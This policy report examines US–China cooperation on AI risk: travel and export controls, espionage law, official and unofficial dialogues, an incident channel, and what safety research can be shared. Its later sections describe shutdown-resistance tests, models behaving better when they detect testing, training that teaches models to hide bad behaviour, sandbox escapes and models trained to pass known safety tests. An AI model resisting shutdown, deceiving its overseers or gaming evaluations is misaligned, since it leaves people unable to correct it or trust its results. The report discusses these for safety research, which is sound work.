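Officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration agency gave their reasons for Order 841 in Xinhua's *三部门负责人就《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》答记者问* (2026). They said that criminals had tricked some Chinese citizens into going abroad to work in online fraud and gambling, and that other people had left the country in violation of the rules and then illegally transferred technology. A commentary in the state newspaper Legal Daily, *坚持立法为民 不断健全出境入境安全保障制度* (2026), mostly emphasizes protecting citizens overseas.

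The immigration agency denied that it was tightening travel in general. It said in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that the regulation would not affect tourism, family visits, study or business. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University told the state-run newspaper that the technology ground did not target academic exchanges. These assurances cover the published regulation, not the informal approvals that Bloomberg described.

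The security argument for controlling travel is reasonable. Engineers who have trained frontier models know much of what a rival would want to learn about the process, and requiring an export licence for software does not stop them from explaining it in conversation. The United States has the same problem, as Linwei Ding's theft of Google's files showed.

Experts quoted in Global Times also note that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. The comparison is partly fair. The department refused Linus Pauling a passport in 1952, but the Supreme Court later stopped it from refusing passports because of a citizen's beliefs and associations. The modern American rule also depends on what a person is doing abroad, whereas the reported Chinese approvals apply to people solely because they are good at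 AI.

The controls could cause Beijing to lose some of the talent it wants to keep. In its September report, Bloomberg suggested that engineers might have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad. This prediction can't be checked against the available data on where AI researchers work, which end in 2025, before the reported approvals.

### The draft export controls

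On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

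Suppose a team in Shanghai has built a test of whether AI agents deceive their users, and a laboratory in Boston wants to use it. The draft would treat different ways of sharing the work differently:

- If the team has already published the method and code, the Boston laboratory can use them freely.
- If the team wants to release the code as open source for the first time, and the code contains a listed technology, it would apparently need a licence but could use the simpler procedure.
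- If it wants to send the same code privately, it might need an ordinary licence.
- If the Americans want to put the test questions to a Chinese model through a website or programming interface, the draft does not apply.
- If they want a copy of a restricted model on their own computers, so that they can study its internal workings, the draft would apply.

A list of test questions doesn't obviously belong to any of the reported categories, but a testing tool that contains a working agent might. The exemption is least useful for the most sensitive safety findings. A team that finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent should not publish it, so it could not rely on the exemption when warning a foreign laboratory. A licensing officer who took the ministry's aim of preventing misuse seriously might approve the warning quickly, but that would depend on the final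 wording and the officer's judgement.

Restrictions on transferring controlled technology may apply to conversations as well as files. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as a transfer.

### Espionage law and foreign visitors

China revised its anti-espionage law in April 2023, and the changes took effect that July. The old law mainly protected state secrets and intelligence. The revised law also covers other "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, without defining them. State security officers may inspect a suspect's electronic devices. They may also stop anyone they suspect of espionage, including foreigners, from leaving the country.

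Foreign visitors had reason to worry even before the revision took effect. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five local employees. That month they also detained a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to three and a half years for espionage. In June 2026 they detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan. According to AFP, the US government says China is holding him improperly, and the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. None of these cases involved AI safety research, and they do not show how many researchers have stayed away.

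Order 841's exit bans apply only to Chinese citizens, but CISTEC notes that the 2013 law lets officials stop foreigners who are criminal suspects from leaving. They could use that power against a visitor accused of breaking Chinese export rules. GRICI, a Japanese institute that studies China, warns that the ordinary commercial activity of Japanese companies and researchers increasingly overlaps with national-security enforcement.

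The vague wording about data is a particular problem for evaluations. An American visitor might fly home with records of a test in which a model found weaknesses in software that Chinese power stations use. She would see the records as safety data, but a security officer could reasonably see them as a guide to attacking the power grid. Ordinary benchmark scores should cause much less trouble. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation has been exempt from China's official security assessment for data exports, as long as it includes no personal information or "important data".

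In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, according to InternetUA's summary of a Gizmodo report. Anthropic had counted more than 23 million queries from Moonshot between May and July and said that some of the material it received contained names and email addresses. American agencies had complained that Claude's answers were going to China, while the Chinese regulator was worried about what the companies had sent to America. A Chinese safety team that tested an American model with real users' conversations could face the same objection.

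### Permission and accusation

Chinese officials more often decide beforehand what scientists may do, while American pressure on scientists has come mainly from investigations afterwards. Both countries use both methods, since the United States also requires export licences and visas, and China also prosecutes people for espionage. But the difference in emphasis affects who gives up a project and what happens to them.

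In the earlier invented example, any chance of an investigation above 1.4 percent was enough to make an American scientist drop a joint paper. Suppose a Chinese engineer values a trip abroad at 10 weeks of work and needs one week to apply for permission. If r is the chance of refusal, she should apply whenever

(1 − r) × 10 > 1

which holds for any chance of refusal below 90 percent. A permission system of this kind mainly stops the trips that officials refuse. Fear of investigation can also stop work to which no official would have objected.

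The advantage disappears if applying is itself dangerous. An engineer may never apply if she expects her application to mark her as a possible emigrant and bring restrictions on her family. Her employer would then have no refusal on file, just as there is no case file on an American who quietly drops a paper.

An American investigation can harm a researcher far more than a Chinese travel restriction, but it is easier to contest in public. Gang Chen spent a year under indictment before prosecutors dropped the case. A Chinese engineer who cannot travel may keep her job and reputation, but she has little chance of a public hearing. Song and Guan point out that one authority can impose an exit ban on someone even when that person's own organisation has approved the trip.

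### Which safety researchers are affected?

The new approvals reportedly apply to founders, executives and leading engineers at private companies. No published account identifies a safety researcher among them. But a company's senior safety staff could easily be included, since testing an unreleased model requires knowing a great deal about it.

Researchers at universities and state institutes have faced travel controls for longer. 吳 reports that key university researchers and nuclear scientists already faced exit limits, which sometimes covered their families. According to Song and Guan, Chinese law also treats people who manage publicly funded research bodies as public officials. That category probably includes senior figures such as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Order 841 does not require public officials to get approval for every trip, but their employers may require it and keep their passports.

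A state post can also make travel easier, because a professor who represents her institute at a foreign meeting has an official reason to go. Chinese professors have continued to attend international meetings on AI safety, so the older controls do not stop all of them. The newer controls are more likely to keep company staff at home, and those are the people who know how Chinese developers test models before release. A DeepSeek engineer could still join a meeting by video, as Xue and Zeng did with Senator Sanders, but the export rules would apply to any controlled technology she described.

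## How far has suspicion held back US–China dialogue on AI risk?

Suspicion of individuals has had very little effect on official talks so far. Disagreement over chips and a change of president did much more to halt the talks after 2024, and new models that were unusually good at hacking helped to restart them in 2026. Unofficial meetings continued throughout, even though their participants have less protection than diplomats. Suspicion may do more harm from now on, because the two governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and will need experts to work out how.

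### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for a second round.

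The two sides came to Geneva to discuss different things. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The Asia Society analysis describes technical expertise at the meeting as "sorely lacking". Both accounts could be right if the American experts were few or junior. The delegates were there on government orders, and nobody seems to have questioned their loyalty. The clash of agendas, which came largely from the dispute over chips, best explains the poor result.

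Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US had published much the same policy in 2022, so the statement required no new concession from it, and neither side had to inspect anything. aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. The talks may have helped, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The agreement probably succeeded because it required little of either government and no technical work.

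### Two years without talks

Officials did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026. The Asia Society analysis attributes this to the change of president, because the Geneva channel had depended on White House staff and a State Department post that did not outlast the Biden administration. President Trump also wanted fewer rules for AI. He revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, and his government refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September, according to China Focus, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

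American reluctance to accept rules is a good explanation for 2025, but the Biden administration did want rules, and it still held no second round of talks in the eight months it had left after Geneva. Disappointment with the first round and the coming election are more likely reasons for that.

Fear of accusation is a poor explanation for the halt in official talks. Professors at unofficial meetings have less protection than diplomats, so if fear had been the main obstacle, they should have stopped meeting first. But the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, while the diplomats did not meet. The comparison is imperfect because private foundations pay for most unofficial meetings, which can continue without government approval. Some invited scientists may also have stayed away without saying why.

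### How the talks restarted

By spring 2026, new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer expected Chinese models to catch up soon, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said its purpose was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

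The best explanation for this advance is a new danger to both countries, although the presidents also wanted results to announce. China's foreign ministry published the agreement as a formal outcome of the summit. The US government issued no matching statement, though Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three "most important achievements".

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen. In 1958, American and Soviet experts on nuclear testing began meeting less than eight weeks after Khrushchev agreed to a meeting, and they met for seven weeks. The first exchange of 2026 took place in New York on 20 September, during a day of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)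 covers AI in one sentence and mentions no technical experts. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the US and China agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

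The two governments' published versions of the AI agreement differ slightly. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council put it "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still refers to AI.

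### The incident channel

The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent built by an American company malfunctioned and started breaking into a Chinese bank's computers, officials in Beijing could mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate, a danger Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out before the May summit. An early message from Washington might keep them from retaliating.

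Neither government has explained how this would work. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks, including how quickly a country must report, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report.

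The American government also cannot warn anyone about an incident until it learns of it. Its testing arrangements with the leading developers are voluntary, and a company whose model had just attacked a foreign bank would have reason to consult its lawyers before telling the government.

Deciding whether to believe the message is harder, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese officials think 80 of every 100 such break-ins would be accidents and 20 would be attacks. If Washington always claims an accident, its message should not change their estimate that the chance of an accident is 80 percent. Now suppose Washington also sends the agent's activity logs, and a deliberate attacker could fake convincing logs only a quarter of the time. Convincing logs would then accompany all 80 accidents but only 5 of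 the 20 attacks, which raises the chance of an accident to 80 out of 85, or 94 percent.

Someone in Beijing has to be able to tell real logs from fake ones, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on what the logs should contain, so a phone line between two trade negotiators would not be enough.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention military decisions or a new round of the dialogue.

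Bessent gave a more specific version the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described an agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first promise is broader. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break it, but probably not the second. Until Beijing confirms one of them or the governments publish a text, it is safer to treat the agreement as Bessent's account of a conversation than as equivalent to the Lima statement.

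There is no clear evidence that the separate round planned for November took place. In October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask "the responsible department" without naming it, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the next round as scheduled by the governments for November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a date, agenda or list of participants.

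*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on the day of the summit that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November. Because China publicised that meeting, the silence about AI suggests that the November round was delayed, though the officials could have met privately. The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue.

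If the round was delayed, suspicion of individuals was probably not the reason. The year's most prominent spying allegation, about the companion of Nvidia's chief executive, had become public only weeks earlier, but Bessent said the presidents did not discuss it. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where trade is the more urgent topic because their tariff truce expires on 10 January.

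### Chips, rules and missing institutions

The dispute over chips is a less convincing explanation in 2026 than it was in 2024. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport two days later. The restrictions may have soured the working-level talks in ways outsiders can't see, but they did not stop the presidents from discussing AI. Singer thinks chips and AI safety should be kept separate, and opposes any deal trading chips for Chinese promises on safety.

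Reluctance to accept new rules better explains than suspicion does why the governments agreed to exchange messages and views but not to limit anything. Trump said in September that he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported.

China has its own objections. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American systems for assessing risk. China's foreign ministry said in September, according to Xinhua, that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. A standing dialogue lets both governments talk without settling these disagreements.

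The Asia Society analysis offers a more practical explanation, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test frontier models cannot make commitments for their governments, and the officials with that authority lack the technical expertise.

NIST's testing centre has more experience evaluating frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has few staff for the job and has not traditionally worked on AI. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, and several agencies have been competing to control it.

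China also lacks an obvious negotiator on AI risk. The foreign ministry represents the country abroad but cannot direct the agencies that regulate AI, plan the industry or handle security. Vice Premier He Lifeng has the rank to negotiate, but his main responsibilities are trade and finance. The association that represents China's safety institutes is well connected but has no power to negotiate.

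This explanation fits the eighteen-week delay and the vagueness of the incident channel. It explains the longer halt less well, because neither government had solved the problem by September 2026, yet they reached an agreement once both presidents wanted one. Institutions can also be weak because governments give the issue low priority. Eisenhower had no existing agency for monitoring Soviet nuclear tests either, but he found seismologists to send to Geneva.

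According to the Asia Society analysis, American officials, including those at the testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. Suspicion may have contributed, but the analysis does not explain why they kept their distance. The officials may have worried about how the contact would look, been ordered to stay away, or had too much other work. Researchers could find out by asking former staff.

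In April, four days after Collin Burns became head of the centre, the White House forced him out because he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Anthropic is American, so this isn't political suspicion as this report uses the term, but it removed a technical expert from the top of the centre about three weeks before the Beijing summit.

### The unofficial dialogues

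The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together some of the field's most senior scientists, who have met in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended the Shanghai session. Zhang Yaqin, who runs Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research, has also signed the group's statements.

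Their requests have become more detailed over the years. At the first session, in October 2023, they called on governments to register the most capable models and on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines". They declared that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- seek undue power;
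- help people to build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The participants in Venice that September proposed that national safety authorities report incidents to one another and prepare joint emergency plans. In Shanghai in 2025, participants focused on deception by AI systems and asked developers to demonstrate that a model was safe before releasing it. Most of these requests are addressed to governments or companies, which the scientists do not control. A scientist can sign such a statement without sharing code, data or access to a model, so the main risk is how people at home will interpret her signature.

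The workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March 2026 was smaller and more practical. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI and discussed how governments could coordinate. Official talks were still frozen at the time, two months before the Beijing summit. There is no public sign that the participants helped prepare the summit.

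### Did governments listen?

Nobody has shown that these meetings changed a government's decision. The best evidence that they might have is that governments later took steps resembling what experts had proposed. The scientists in Venice wanted incident reporting two years before Washington and Beijing agreed to it. Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua runs the long-standing unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution. In May 2026, aisafetychina reports, she called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, and the governments announced their channel four months later.

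But a channel for emergencies is a fairly obvious idea, and the two countries already had military hotlines to copy. Bessent could easily have thought of it because he was worried about banks. There is stronger evidence that the Cold War's Pugwash conferences influenced governments, because Khrushchev took up their proposal for automatic seismic stations in a letter to Kennedy. A similar document may exist for the AI channel, but none has become public.

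Chinese participants have an easier route to their government than American ones do. China's foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who advises the cabinet. In Washington, according to China Focus, the experts who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate professional circles. For example, no formal process brings the definitions in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms, updated in January 2026, to the people who write standards at NIST.

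If this is right, Beijing may learn more about American thinking from unofficial talks than Washington learns about Chinese thinking. Critics can treat that as a reason to end the talks, though American officials could fix much of the imbalance by asking participants what they learned.

### Why did scrutiny increase while the leaders were talking?

The leaders reopened talks in the same months in which both governments, and members of Congress, were paying closer attention to individuals.

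| 2026 | Talks on AI risk | Scrutiny of people |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Beijing summit agrees on a dialogue | Politicians attack the Sanders panel; Chinese AI staff reportedly need approval to travel |
| June–July | None announced | Members of Congress ask for foreign-influence investigations; China issues new exit rules |
| September | First exchange; agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | House chairmen ask for a tax investigation; Chinese travel controls reportedly extend to families |
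| November | Presidents meet in Shenzhen | Nvidia's chief executive resigns, then returns |

Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that two days before Trump landed in Beijing, federal prosecutors also made public a case against the mayor of Arcadia, California, whom they accused of working illegally for the Chinese government. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it would have reminded Americans with Chinese contacts that summits did not protect them.

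The overlap arose partly because different people were responsible. Presidents and finance officials ran the talks, while prosecutors and members of Congress pursued individuals. This explains Senator Cotton's letter, but not the conduct of Bessent, who denounced the Sanders panel in April and was promoting talks with China two weeks later.

His two positions are consistent if he thinks governments should handle contact with China. He objected to foreign experts advising the public on American rules, but not to negotiating with foreign officials himself. Beijing applies similar logic to travel, letting officials decide which engineers go abroad while official delegations travel freely. On this view, the official dialogue and the pressure on individuals are parts of the same policy.

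More powerful AI could also have caused both developments. A model that can break into banks gives rivals a reason to exchange warnings, and it makes the people who know how to build it more valuable and more worrying to their own governments. This explains the timing better than a deliberate plan does, since the talks and many of the new restrictions followed the release of such models. But it doesn't explain why people who knew no secrets, like the guests on a public livestream, came under suspicion. Domestic politics explains that better, and it played a large part in the quarrel over American data centres.

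Better relations between US and Chinese leaders are weak evidence that contact with China is safe for researchers. Cotton requested an investigation less than a month after the May summit.

### Can official talks work without free contact between experts?

How far suspicion has held back dialogue depends on what the governments want to agree on. The Lima statement needed no contact between scientists, because a president can promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons without it. The agreement to set up an incident channel needed little contact, because negotiators can write "serious incident" into a text and define it later.

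Experts are needed to settle the definition. They would have to decide, for example, whether a model that copies itself during a test has escaped or merely followed a badly written instruction. Governments can appoint experts to answer such questions, as they did in 1958, and give them official protection. The 1958 talks produced a detailed monitoring plan in seven weeks, so serious technical work doesn't require free contact.

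Official experts have limits, though. When American and Soviet seismologists later argued about how to read new data, every scientist's position matched his nationality. Changing one's mind is easier for a professor at a workshop than for an appointed expert facing the other delegation, because the expert would be making a concession on her government's behalf. Free contact also lets scientists learn who on the other side is competent before the governments choose their delegations. Without it, officials may have to judge competence by job title.

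Secrecy makes dialogue harder for the Americans. The Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so some of the people who know most about dangerous capabilities cannot discuss their work freely with other Americans, let alone with Chinese scientists. Much of the remaining expertise is inside private companies. In China, company engineers with equivalent knowledge reportedly need permission to travel.

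An obvious way to fill the gap is to recruit scientists who already know their foreign counterparts, but they are also the people most exposed to suspicion. The long record of Chinese contacts that makes a researcher useful to a delegation can make her look like a risk to the official vetting it. A careful official might reject her and choose somebody who has never been to Beijing. That would make the delegation easier to defend in Congress but less able to judge what the Chinese side told it.

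The Asia Society analysis recommends that American officials get to know China's safety scientists, and suggests watching whether Beijing puts Zeng Yi on its team. Zeng would be a sensible choice, given his technical knowledge and his experience at the United Nations. He also spoke on the Sanders panel, which Cotton cited when he asked for an investigation. If Zeng joins the official talks, American negotiators will need advice from people who know his work, and some of those people may have worried in recent months about being asked how they know him.

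## Which safety research, evaluations and standards can the two countries share, and under what protections?

The United States and China can agree on written procedures, such as a common format for incident reports, at little risk to either. They can also exchange most methods for testing whether a model resists human control. Detailed test questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks are too dangerous to exchange because they would help an attacker. Protecting the people involved is harder, because the two governments' main agreement on scientific cooperation excludes AI development and leaves out researchers at universities and companies.

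### How risky is each kind of work?

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical work (verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations) against the four dangers they see in cooperation between rivals. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for example that its developer used no more than a stated amount of computing power. Protocols are written procedures, including safety standards. Infrastructure is the equipment and software that researchers use, such as computing clusters and programs for running tests.

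| Area | Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

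Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because writing down what both sides already know teaches neither much. Verification is also suitable, since the partners can agree beforehand exactly what to check. Bucknall and colleagues use the Open Skies Treaty as a model, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector counting chips in a data centre may also see its security measures, and a rival who helps write the verification software could hide a flaw that makes cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

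Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other things. For example, a computing cluster bought for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations get a worse rating than protocols mainly because some require expert knowledge of weapons.

No area gets a "high" rating, which may surprise a security official. The ratings are the judgement of 22 scholars, not measurements. The paper also deliberately leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so the table can help show that an incident form is safer to share than a cyberattack test, but not which would prevent more harm.

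The paper also distinguishes collaboration, in which partners do the work together, from coordination, in which they pursue the same goal separately. For example, two laboratories are coordinating if each runs the same published test at its own site, which requires no travel or access to the other's computers.

### Where do the two countries already agree?

A low-risk topic is of little use for cooperation unless both countries care about it. To find common concerns, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and technical papers on new models. Researchers read them in the original languages, marked 430 passages that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI, and rated the two countries' agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

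They found strong agreement on two risks, unreliable systems and users who know too little about the systems they deal with. Agreement was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting outside groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, outside audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It was weak on subjects including privacy and legal liability.

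The word "moderate" can hide a large difference between the two countries' approaches. In American documents, the question is whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical weapon. A Chinese state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also tests models on hazardous chemicals, but it put them in the same category of illegal content as gambling and pornography. In 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in one version of a safety standard, then removed the mention from a later draft.

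Much of the study's American evidence is also out of date. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. Some of the agreement may therefore be between an abandoned American policy and Chinese companies that don't represent their government. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the order was revoked but expect American interest in international standards to continue.

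They recommend that the governments discuss evaluations related to national security and ways to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists. They would leave ordinary product safety to technical standards talks that exclude national security. They also suggest that C2PA, an industry coalition for labelling AI-generated content, bring in Chinese companies or set up a separate dialogue with them.

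Together, the two studies show that topics more relevant to catastrophe usually involve more sensitive details. Reliability and transparency are the easiest subjects to discuss, but a standard for either would do little to stop a terrorist from making a virus.

### Testing whether a model resists control

Suppose a university group in Boston and another in Shanghai want to exchange methods for testing whether an AI agent will let people switch it off. In one such test, researchers give the agent a task on a simulated computer and let it discover that an operator is about to shut it down. Then they record whether it allows the shutdown or disables the switch. They repeat the test after removing clues that the situation is artificial, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

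The method would do little to make anyone's models more capable, since it measures a tendency. A rival could gain more from the tools around it. Testers use elicitation techniques to get a model's best performance, and these can also improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers now build the instruction into their products. If the Boston group has written software that makes agents much better at long tasks, a competitor would want that software rather than the method.

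The test requires no secrets from fields other than AI unless the simulated computer copies a real network. A dishonest partner could hide malicious code in the test software, but the groups can avoid this risk by exchanging written descriptions of the test and writing their own code.

The gain for safety is that each group could interpret the other's results. If a model resists shutdown in a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance at all in n runs is

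(1 − r)ⁿ

If a model resists once in 200 runs on average, a laboratory that does 100 runs has a 61 percent chance of missing the problem. With 600 runs, the chance falls to 5 percent. Two reports of "no resistance found" can therefore mean very different things, and the groups can fix this by agreeing to state the number of runs.

They could withhold their agent software, transcripts from unreleased models and a few versions of the test. Even partners who trust each other need some private versions, because a developer could train a model to pass the known ones.

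Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges of this sort at a Brookings event in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also asked how to build isolated test environments, or "sandboxes", that models can't escape. That topic needs more care because, while general design principles are fairly safe to discuss, an account of how a model escaped one company's sandbox could help somebody break into another's.

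### Test questions on weapons and cyberattacks

A set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous is risky to share, particularly with the answers, which are partly a manual. Even the questions alone reveal which steps specialists consider difficult. A weapons developer could also use a model's scores to judge whether it is becoming more useful to them, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues warn about. Questions in cyberattack tests may also describe weaknesses in software that is still in use.

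Sharing a safety test's questions could make the test less reliable, because developers who have seen them can train a model to refuse those particular requests. The model would then appear safe while still answering the same requests when they are worded differently.

If American and Chinese testers both found that new models had crossed the same danger threshold, each government would have better evidence that the danger extended beyond one country's models. The testers wouldn't need identical questions to make this comparison. They could share the broad subjects, the grading rules, the amount of help the model received and the overall result, without disclosing the questions or answers to each other.

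A technical alternative is a secure testing environment. In principle, one side supplies the questions, the other supplies the model, and a sealed computer releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such a system can keep test data private. Both countries would still have to trust that the computer, like any jointly built equipment, has no hidden flaws. The approach is a promising research topic but a poor choice for testing models on real weapons questions soon.

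### A common incident report

The two governments will need a common way to describe incidents for the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. A form might record when the event happened, what kind of system was involved, whether a person authorised its actions, what harm followed, whether the system was still running and whom to call.

A blank form tells a rival almost nothing, which is why protocols score so well in the table. A completed form, however, may identify a company with poor security or describe an attack that still works. Governments could withhold the developer's name, the exact technique and the model's internal details, at least until the company had fixed the flaw. They would still have to share the facts the other side needs to protect itself, such as which systems the agent was attacking.

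Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested at the October event that the governments begin with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. These incidents would allow an easy trial of the form. Suppose officials in each country classify the same 100 public incidents, and each side marks 20 as serious. They could agree on 84 of the 100 even if the Chinese officials marked only 12 of the 20 that the Americans thought serious. In real emergencies, the same disagreement would leave the Americans without 8 of the 20 warnings they wanted. A trial on old cases would expose the disagreement before anyone depended on the form.

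Even a good form doesn't guarantee that the other side will respond. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who is now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, recalls that after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Safety methods that also improve models

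Training methods that make a model both safer and more useful are the hardest material to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model safer and teaches it to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. A partner who receives an improved version for safety reasons can use it to sell a better chatbot or improve a military system.

The risk of sharing a method depends first on whether it is already public. Explaining the basic technique to a Chinese laboratory today would tell it nothing new. Explaining an unpublished way to get the same result with a tenth of the human ratings would help it substantially. Publishing that method would avoid favouring one partner, but the laboratory that was behind would still gain more than the one that invented it.

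Researchers can sometimes warn others about a safety problem without sharing everything needed to reproduce it. A company could report that a training method had taught its model to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, and explain how it noticed, without releasing the training data. Other companies would then know what to look for.

People disagree about whether helping a rival catch up also reduces safety. In a policy memo reported by Domino Theory in May 2026, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products faster and test them less. Anthropic competes with those companies, but the argument is plausible. The risk of not sharing is that a Chinese developer releases a capable but badly trained model that anyone can download. Which risk is greater depends on how much the particular method adds to capability, so a general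 rule for or against sharing "alignment research" is not much use.

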